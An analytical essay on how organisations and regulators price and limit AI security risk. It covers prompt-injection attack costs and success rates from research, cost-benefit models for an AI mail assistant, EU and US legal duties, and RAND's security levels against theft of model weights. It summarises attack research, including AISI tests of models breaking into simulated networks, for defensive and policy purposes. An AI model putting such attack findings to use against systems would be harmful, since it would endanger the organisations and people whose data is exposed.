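Real attackers also react to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that the defender's best spending level may be as high as the entire potential loss. It can also jump from that level to nothing as the system's initial vulnerability changes. This is plausible because an attacker who expects to gain €10,000 will give up once an attack costs €10,001, but may barely be deterred by a defence that raises the cost from €100 to €1,000.

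By this measure, current defences against prompt injection are weak deterrents. In *SecPO*, a successful attack cost an average of $5.92 against a model with an earlier defence and $34.90 against the same model with the new one. The new defence also cut the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeded from 78.8% to 8.8%. But anyone who hopes to steal something worth thousands of euros can easily afford $35, or several failures at that price.

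### Few records and shared failures

The insurer could consult decades of claims to estimate its fire risk, but AI incidents have no comparable record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclosed about them, relies on databases built from media coverage. These databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. The researchers also couldn't observe what the incidents cost. Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't be enough to calculate the success rate $p$, which also requires a count of failed attacks.

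An incident appears in a database only if someone detects, reports and records it, so *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) expects data on cyber incidents in general to stay scarce. It cites research showing that recorded data breaches in the United States rose substantially after states began to require companies to report them. A rising count can therefore reflect better reporting as well as more attacks. Information on AI incidents is also hard to get in financial services, where people interviewed for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) described compliance teams that relied on news links their colleagues happened to share.

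Test results are a poor substitute for such records, partly because they vary widely between uses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that attacks on an undefended model succeeded 58% of the time in a simulated Slack workspace, 19% of the time in a banking application and never in an office application. A company that entered 0% in the formula would conclude that no protection was worth paying for. The researchers tested only one model, which was weak.

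Many insurers, whose business depends on estimating losses, are avoiding AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the US think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, lists very large possible losses and insurers' lack of information about their customers among the main obstacles to insuring AI.

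A few insurers cover AI. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers could use test scores in place of some of the missing claims data. They also warn that claims data would go out of date quickly, since the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Trout works for a specialist AI insurance company and so benefits if such cover becomes common, but the warning also applies to that company's own data.

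A single weakness can also let many attacks succeed. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a fault in one provider's model could cause losses at many companies at once. The same can happen within one company. *Learning to Inject* (2026) found that one recurring text pattern worked in dozens of combinations of tasks and attacks on a single commercial model.

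Clustering affects the insurer's 5% limit on the yearly chance of any breach. With approval, the insurer expects 0.1 successful attacks a year. Suppose these come in bursts, with a 1% chance each year that an attacker finds a text that works ten times. The expected loss is still €25,000, and the chance of any breach falls from 9.5% to 1%, which is within the limit. But a burst would cost the insurer €2.5 million, and the limit does nothing to prevent that. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the spending model to clustered attacks, but the company still has to estimate how strongly the attacks it faces cluster.

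### Attacks are getting cheaper

Estimates of future attacks also depend on what the attacks cost, and AI is reducing that cost quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run, without human help, while an older model failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median cost of a successful run as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

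Criminals can't necessarily do the same to a real company for $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error made the test easier. The test also concerned ordinary computer security rather than attacks on a model. But models with public weights can run without a vendor's safeguards, and AISI found in 2025 that these models were only six to ten months behind the best ones in cyber ability. The gap later narrowed, though AISI cautions that the narrowing may not continue. A company planning a year ahead should therefore consider what today's best models can do with their safeguards off.

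On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said cheap, capable open models had helped to lower attackers' costs. It added that the attacks were noisy and used no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all of them.

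A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't prove that attacks overall are succeeding more often. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation.

Forecasts of how quickly AI cyber capability will grow have gone out of date within months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

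The cost of AISI's runs fell from $429 to $168. If the cost of hostile emails fell by the same factor and attackers kept spending the same amount, they could send about 2.6 times as many. Human approval would still have the highest expected value for the insurer unless successful attacks rose more than 7.5-fold. But the chance of a breach in read-only use, the insurer's safest option, would rise from 2% to about 5%, which is right at the insurer's limit.

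Cheaper attacks could also change the studio's decision. If an attack costs a tenth as much, attackers can profit from victims worth a tenth as much. The studio should switch from full autonomy to human approval if successful attacks become about 5.6 times as frequent, and a company that was previously not worth attacking could see an increase that large.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

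Organisations can use ranges to deal with uncertain inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for AI-assisted attacks. It represents each scenario as a network of factors that influence one another, then draws many random samples to examine how uncertain the total risk is and which factors contribute most to that uncertainty. A small company can do a simple version in a spreadsheet. The table shows the insurer's net value if every success rate is a tenth of its estimate, equal to it, or ten times higher.

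| Use | A tenth | As estimated | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | €375,000 | €150,000 | −€2,100,000 |
| Human approval | €297,500 | €275,000 | €50,000 |
| Read-only | €149,500 | €145,000 | €100,000 |

If the insurer has no idea which column is right, it can rule out full autonomy unless it is prepared to risk losing €2.1 million. Read-only use has the best worst-case result, at €100,000. But the insurer could also compare the regret from each choice, which is the difference between its result and the best result in the same column. The largest regret is €77,500 for approval and €225,500 for read-only use. Approval therefore seems a reasonable choice for a company that could survive a breach.

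The insurer may be willing to guess how likely each column is. If it considers only the last two, it should choose read-only use only when it thinks the tenfold rates are more than 72% likely. But even a 5% chance that a new technique makes every attack 150 times more likely to succeed is enough to make read-only use the better choice on average. Leaving such cases out of the range because they seem unlikely can therefore lead to the wrong decision.

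Another approach is to limit the worst case, which doesn't require any probabilities. The insurer decides how much it could afford to lose in one incident and restricts the assistant until an attacker who controlled it could not cause a larger loss. For example, the assistant might be able to access only the last 30 days of mail and send at most 20 messages a day. Suppose such caps reduced the loss per success to €100,000 without making the assistant less useful. Full autonomy would then net €300,000, slightly more than the €290,000 from approval, but it would still fail the 5% limit.

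A cap on each incident doesn't limit the total across several incidents, so the insurer also needs a monthly or yearly cap. It also has to decide which worst cases to take seriously. Someone can always imagine a single leaked email that starts a ruinous lawsuit, and to rule this out completely, a company would have to ban email, with or without an assistant.

The insurer could also start with a reversible pilot, running the assistant read-only for three months before deciding whether to allow more. This costs about €32,500 in expected value compared with approval from the start. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reviews research on the similar question of when to spend on security. Postponing an investment until uncertainty falls can be worthwhile, though companies that share information about attacks have less reason to wait. Unlike postponing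 a defence, postponing a risky feature doesn't leave a company exposed in the meantime.

A three-month pilot won't measure how often hostile messages succeed, because the assistant would receive only about 50 of them. Even if none succeeded, the insurer could be confident only that the success rate was below about 6%, which is 120 times the estimate for approval.

A pilot can measure other inputs quite well, such as how much time the assistant saves and how many hostile messages arrive. It can also show how well employees check the assistant's actions. Suppose the entire difference between 0.5% and 0.05% comes from employees rejecting harmful actions. Approval then has the best expected value for the insurer if employees stop at least 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. To test this, the insurer could mix 50 fake harmful actions into the approval queue. If employees rejected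 35 of them, or 70%, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the insurer could be fairly confident that the true rejection rate was above 40%, at least for attacks like the fake ones.

The insurer can also limit its losses by turning the assistant off. At ten times the estimated success rates, full autonomy leads to ten breaches a year and a loss of €2.1 million if the insurer keeps the assistant running. If it notices the first breach and turns the assistant off for good, it loses about €210,000 on average. This doesn't help if the breach goes unnoticed, and it can't make leaked information secret again. A pilot should therefore begin with mail whose publication the insurer could tolerate.

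### The objection of false precision

Critics can reasonably object that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. If an analyst guesses the number of attacks, the success rate and the loss, the result is also a guess, but a director who sees "€275,000" on a slide may treat it like a figure from the accounts. An analyst who wants a project to go ahead can also choose inputs that favour it, and there is too little data for anyone to easily prove those inputs wrong.

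A company that refuses to calculate still has to choose, and its choice implies an assumption about how much breaches cost or how often they happen. If the insurer picks full autonomy over approval because the risk "feels low", it is acting as if breaches cost less than about €111,000 each, or happen less than half as often as estimated. Writing this down lets the claims manager object that the last leak cost €300,000.

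The insurer also needs much less precision than the objection implies. If the success rates rise and fall together, approval has the highest expected value whenever the success rate with approval in place is between about 0.02% and 0.4%, a 17-fold range. Experts whose estimates differ by a factor of five may therefore recommend the same control. If their estimates fall on both sides of a boundary, the calculation can't determine which control is best, and the insurer should favour an option it can reverse.

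The objection is much stronger when a company uses the formula to justify a close result. If one filter comes out €3,000 a year ahead of another but the success rates could be wrong by a factor of ten, the difference means nothing, and the company should choose the filter that is easier to maintain or replace. It should also round the results, show the point at which the choice would change, and record where each input came from so that it can check some of them later. If the insurer predicted 200 hostile messages a year and its filter catches 400 in the first three months, the insurer should redo the calculation without waiting for a breach.

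## When the choice is not the organisation's alone

The insurer counted only its own losses. It considered harm to its policyholders, whose letters and medical reports could leak, only if they might sue or take their business elsewhere. An organisation that reasons this way will buy too little protection whenever other people bear part of the harm.

Suppose a leak of patient records would cost a hospital €200,000 and its patients together €1.8 million, through fraud, lost jobs and distress. A control that costs €50,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 10% to 2%. This would save the hospital an average of €16,000 a year, so a hospital that considers only its own finances will reject the control. But it would save the hospital and its patients a combined €160,000 a year on average, more than three times what the control costs.

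The Gordon-Loeb model shows how large the gap can become. If each euro of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, the share of the risk left at the best spending level is

$$s(z^*) = e^{-kz^*} = \frac{1}{kE}$$

where $E$ is the expected loss that the company counts and $k$ measures how effective its spending is. If it counts only an eighth of the total, it leaves eight times as much risk as would be best for everyone. The company in the earlier example, with an expected loss of €250,000, would spend about €90,000 and leave 29% of the risk. If the total expected loss is €2 million, the best amount is about €240,000, which leaves 3.6%. The extra €150,000 would prevent about €505,000 of losses, seven-eighths of them other people's.

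The gap is smaller where the people at risk can choose. The advertising studio's clients can ask about security before they hand over a campaign, and they can leave after a leak, so the studio bears much of their loss. Patients rarely choose a hospital for its software, and job applicants usually have no say over the tool that screens them. People outside the organisation may also share the benefits. If quicker summaries shorten waiting times, a hospital that ignores this benefit to patients could be too cautious.

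Fines and damages can make an organisation pay for the harm it causes. But if victims trace only one leak in four to its source, each payment has to be four times the harm to have the same effect. And a firm with €1 million in assets can't pay for €50 million of harm, so the threat of a larger bill won't make it more careful. These two problems are the main economic argument for rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

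### Fixed minimums or freedom to choose

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. In *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach*, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) argue that if federal agencies adopt the framework, the US government will have to define its own tolerance, as a company would, and must protect civil rights when it does so. They wrote as a working group of a federal advisory committee, and their paper is not a recommendation by the full committee.

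This claim concerns only the government's own use of AI, so it is narrower than a call for limits on private companies. The reasoning about rights could reach further. A benefits office that wrongly rejected claims because someone had poisoned its model could not excuse the errors by showing that the model saved more money than they cost. A private employer that must not discriminate is in a similar position. But the rights involved do not determine how many days of attack testing are enough for either organisation.

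The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) asked for more in its comments on a draft of the framework. It wanted the communities that AI affects to be "key decision-makers" instead of consultants, with ways to contest decisions and to opt out without penalty. It also asked NIST to address the conflict between organisations that seek profit and societies whose groups tolerate different levels of risk, and to give more guidance on whether to build a system at all. Most of the comments concern bias and data collection, but the point about incentives applies equally to security.

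Affected people can contribute to some of these decisions more easily than to others. Patients know better than the hospital's directors what a leaked diagnosis would do to them, but they are less able to judge how likely a hidden instruction in a referral letter is to cause a leak. A panel of patients could therefore help set the limit on harm, while security staff work out how to meet it. But when a harm could fall on anyone, such as an attack on a power grid using a stolen model, only a government can plausibly speak for everyone at risk.

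Opponents of fixed rules point out that uses vary. A law requiring a person to approve every message an AI system sends would protect the hospital's patients but waste the studio's time. This is a good argument against one rule for everyone, but a law can impose stricter duties where the possible harm is greater.

Small firms are a harder case. A clinic with ten employees may be unable to afford expert testers, but a leak would harm its patients as much as it would harm a large hospital's. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, is meant to reduce the burden without lowering the protection. It lets providers scale their quality management to their size, and smaller ones can use a simplified form for technical documentation, but they must still keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". This mainly reduces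 paperwork, so some small firms may still find testing too expensive and leave the market. Whether that is bad depends on how risky their products were.

The best argument for flexibility is that checklists become outdated, as did the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. In a study of how to protect AI models from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) warns that an organisation may follow an overly flexible framework and still be insecure, while an overly prescriptive one may distract it from its own needs. RAND considers it reasonable for organisations to define their own requirements when the main risk is to their own finances, but sees a problem when their security matters to society at large.

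This is a sensible place to draw the line, but some minimum requirements age much faster than others. A required score on a named test could be useless within a year. Requirements to limit access, hire testers who know the defences, report serious incidents and be able to turn the system off should last much longer. They would stop an organisation from saving money by leaving out the basics, though they wouldn't guarantee that a system resists attack.

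### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a legal minimum for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15(5), these systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The duty covers the same five types of attack as the draft standard prEN 18282 (European Commission, *Article 15*), and the provider must take measures against them "where appropriate".

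The article sets no numerical level. Solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the provider makes the first judgement. Another paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) compares the article with machine learning research and identifies shortcomings in the article. Nolte et al. hoped their analysis would help the people who write the standards and benchmarks.

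A provider under the AI Act has less freedom than an operator under EN 304 223. The Act's risk management rules concern health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider can't call a risk acceptable just because it could afford the loss. An authority can disagree with its choices, and a large company that breaks its duties as a provider faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

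This article would cover few of the systems in the earlier examples, though it would cover a tool that screens job applicants. It probably wouldn't cover the bank's fraud filter, because the Act's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The hospital's summary tool would be covered if it were a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. The studio's model and the mail assistant would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a leak from the mail assistant could do clients serious harm.

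The duty does not apply yet. The European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. It gave the late arrival of standards as one reason. Machinery will instead have matching requirements under its own safety law by August 2028.

Some systems can avoid the new duties for longer. If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. It would then have to meet all of them, including the conformity assessment. This could give a provider a reason to postpone a major security redesign, though an ordinary patch would probably not count as a significant change.

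### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

A provider can meet Article 15(5) without following any standard, but it must then show by its own methods that its measures are appropriate. Following a harmonised standard makes this easier because it creates a presumption of conformity, though authorities can still examine the evidence and find that the system falls short.

CEN and CENELEC must first publish the standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the text accurately reflects the law before submitting it for reference in the Official Journal. In its request for these standards, the Commission notes that the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard, or part of one, covers.

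As of early December 2026, no harmonised standard gave a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5) of the AI Act. EN 18286 has been a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, but it mainly covers quality management. ETSI's EN 304 223 covers attacks, but it is not listed as a harmonised standard under the Act.

The likely candidate is prEN 18282. If it appears in January 2027 as planned, the Commission will have almost eleven months to assess it before the first high-risk duties apply. That seems feasible, since EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after its adoption on 12 July. But if the draft is delayed by a year, the first providers will have to defend their own interpretation of "appropriate".

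### The Cyber Resilience Act and other laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must assess the risks and provide security updates for a support period. If their risk assessment shows that the requirement applies, they must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This is harder to do with language models than with ordinary software, because prompt injection is a known weakness that their makers can't remove. A manufacturer will probably have to show that limits on access make the weakness hard to exploit in its product. A service that runs only on a supplier's servers may fall outside the law unless it supports the functions of a product the law covers.

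Some products will come under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system that meets the conditions set by the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the European Union added it to the AI Act in its 2026 amendments. The rule mostly saves manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. They still can't ignore poisoning by pointing to their ordinary software updates, because the declaration they sign must cover the Article 15 requirements.

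The company with the mail assistant makes no product, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it if the mailbox contains personal data. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk to the people the data describes. The company may consider cost, as it may under EN 304 223, but it can't base its security on its own tolerance for loss instead of the risk to those people. Of the laws discussed here, the GDPR is the most likely to apply to an ordinary office assistant. It does little to protect trade secrets or merger plans that contain no personal data.

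The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) fills one of the gaps in the AI standards by making a financial firm's management body responsible for setting its tolerance for technology risk. Larger firms that regulators select must also let testers imitate real attackers on their live systems, usually at least once every three years. If the insurer in the earlier example were in the EU, its directors would have to choose a limit, but they would have to judge for themselves whether 5% a year was too high.

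US law on medical devices gives the regulator more say. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer of a connected device must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its processes provide "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity. The manufacturer also needs a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. "Reasonable assurance" is as vague as "appropriate", but the FDA judges the evidence before the device reaches patients.

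Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Department of War to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires, including protection for model weights, and to apply it to contractors through its purchasing rules. A separate section requires a department-wide policy on threats such as prompt injection, model tampering and model extraction. Congress left the technical requirements to the department. The act does not regulate companies that sell nothing to the department.

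| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Which level of security is appropriate |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of connected products | Mostly from 11 December 2027; some reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | How to treat the risks found in the assessment |
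| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that handle personal data | Since May 2018 | Which measures suit the risk to people |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other EU financial firms | Since January 2025 | The tolerance level itself |
| Section 524B | Makers of connected medical devices seeking US approval or clearance | Since March 2023 | The methods, subject to the FDA's review |
| Defence act, section 1513 | The Department of War directly; suppliers through contracts | Enacted December 2025 | The contents of the framework |

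### Requirements set by contract

A customer can demand more than the law does. The bank could refuse to buy a fraud model unless the supplier meets every "shall" provision in EN 304 223, pays for an outside attack test each year and reports incidents within 24 hours. Once the supplier signs a contract with those terms, the voluntary standard becomes binding, and the bank can claim damages if the supplier doesn't comply.

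How well this works depends on who needs the deal more. A defence ministry or a large bank can write its own terms, while a small clinic that buys access to a hosted model usually has to accept the supplier's. Clinics could gain more influence by buying as a group or through a public body. Patients would still have no part in the negotiation, so the contract would protect them only as far as the buyer looks after their interests.

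The law can also set some contract terms. DORA requires financial firms to include certain rights in contracts with technology suppliers, such as access to information and, for important functions, inspections. The AI Act, as amended by the European Union, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

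A company should read the supplier's terms before it gives a system a new purpose. If a recruiter uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants, the recruiter becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must then normally give the recruiter documentation, warn it about known failures and let it run tests. But the supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. A recruiter who missed that statement would take on all the provider's duties without any right to the supplier's help.

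### Insurance conditions and AI exclusions

Insurers have influenced ordinary security for years through the questions on their application forms. In 2022, the US insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a customer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the customer had claimed to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but had used it only to protect a firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy over the false answer, although no statute had required the control.

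An insurer could ask similar questions about AI, for example whether an assistant that reads outside email can send messages without approval. This would help with the problem of other people's losses if the policy covers their claims, because the insurer would have to pay for harm to clients and would charge more to a company that puts them at risk. But that price is hard to set with so few past claims.

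Filings counted by CSIS show that many insurers are instead excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Such an exclusion can rule out more claims than a customer expects. If a policy excludes any injury "arising out of" generative AI, the insurer may refuse a claim over a defamatory letter because an AI assistant wrote it, even though it would have paid if an employee had. A separate cyber policy may still cover a data leak, so the company has to compare the wording of both.

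When insurance policies exclude AI losses, a company must pay for those losses itself, so it has more reason to prevent them. But if the company goes bankrupt after a large leak, the victims may get nothing, whereas an insurer could have paid them.

### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

Courts can also turn a voluntary standard into something close to a requirement. In many legal systems, a victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The US judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

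$$B < PL$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of that harm. Here $L$ includes harm to others, which the hospital left out of its own calculation. The control it rejected costs €50,000 a year and would save the patients €144,000, so by this formula the hospital was careless.

Judges rarely have such figures. They look at what similar organisations do and what recognised documents advise. For AI, those documents now include EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090. A lawyer for the patients could ask why the hospital never tested the tool before deployment, when a European standard requires such testing of anyone who claims to follow it. Published guidance also makes it harder to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

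Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have warned of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios. A hospital could likewise be held liable for relying on a filter that everyone knew was weak, even if the whole industry used it. Some legislators give compliance more weight. Since 2018, an Ohio statute has given businesses a defence against certain data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

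A company that writes down its threats, its risk tolerance and its reasons for rejecting a control also creates evidence that a future claimant could use. Some lawyers may therefore advise it to write less. But a company with no records will struggle to show that it considered the risk, and it would fail the documentation duties of EN 304 223 and the AI Act.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets some victims claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. The directive covers only certain harms to individuals, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so a patient injured by a manipulated medical device could use it, but a business whose secrets leaked from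 a mail assistant could not.

### RAND's security levels for model weights

The theft of a frontier model's weights (those of a model at least as capable as the best of its time) is probably the clearest case in which a company's own loss understates the harm. The developer keeps its copy and can go on selling access, but the thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and may use it to attack networks or help design weapons. RAND cites an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. If a theft cost the developer that much but also had a 1-in-100 chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster, the expected public loss would be $1 billion, about five times the developer's loss.

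RAND interviewed about 30 experts in security and AI and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and picking up signals that leak from equipment. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand, and proposed measures for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
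|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
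| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, except for production use |

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are so large. A terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to leave through a connection that carries one megabyte a second, and defenders would have that long to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure highly useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

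The levels are much less exact than key lengths, although they resemble the graded scale that the AI standards lack. An auditor can check whether a company has the listed measures, but not whether those measures would stop a foreign intelligence service. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

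The levels also do not determine how well a company must protect a given model, so somebody still has to decide which attackers to defend it against. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required".

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is a first revision of a standard for the highest level, covering data centres that would have to withstand top-priority state attacks. An essay published by IFP proposes a national effort in the United States to reach that level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind models, with five further levels. Know-how is harder to guard because someone can reveal some of it in a short conversation, which a limit on outgoing data won't prevent.

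### What frontier developers have committed to

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires frontier developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, well before the rules for high-risk systems. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers asks them to specify which kinds of attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. This roughly matches SL3, but the code does not require protection against the best state hackers.

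The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires a provider to assign responsibility for four tasks: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This makes it harder for everyone in a company to assume that someone else is protecting the weights.

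Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. The state can penalise developers for breaking their published frameworks, but they choose the level of protection themselves, so a developer that commits to little can easily comply. Publication does let outsiders criticise a weak framework.

Companies' own policies differ. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels and recommended stronger ones for more dangerous abilities, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It framed these as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's precautions achieve less if another leaves a similar model unprotected. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4, aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers.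 Shortly before the release, it changed its policy so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The change shows how easily a company can move a limit it sets for itself, though there may have been good technical reasons for it.

The usual objections to fixed minimums are weaker for these companies because they are few, can afford expert staff, and protect similar assets in similar ways. Nobody can undo a theft once copies have spread, and no developer could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people. A legal minimum of SL3, revised regularly as attacks change, therefore seems justified for the most dangerous models.

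The case for requiring SL4 or SL5 is less certain. The experts disagree about what these levels need, and the measures could slow research considerably. The benefit also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, protecting them from theft is pointless, and open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. A thief gains only a short advantage from a model that open ones will soon match, but could gain a large one from a much stronger unreleased model. Regulators should therefore base the required level on how much more harm a model could do than models anyone can already download.
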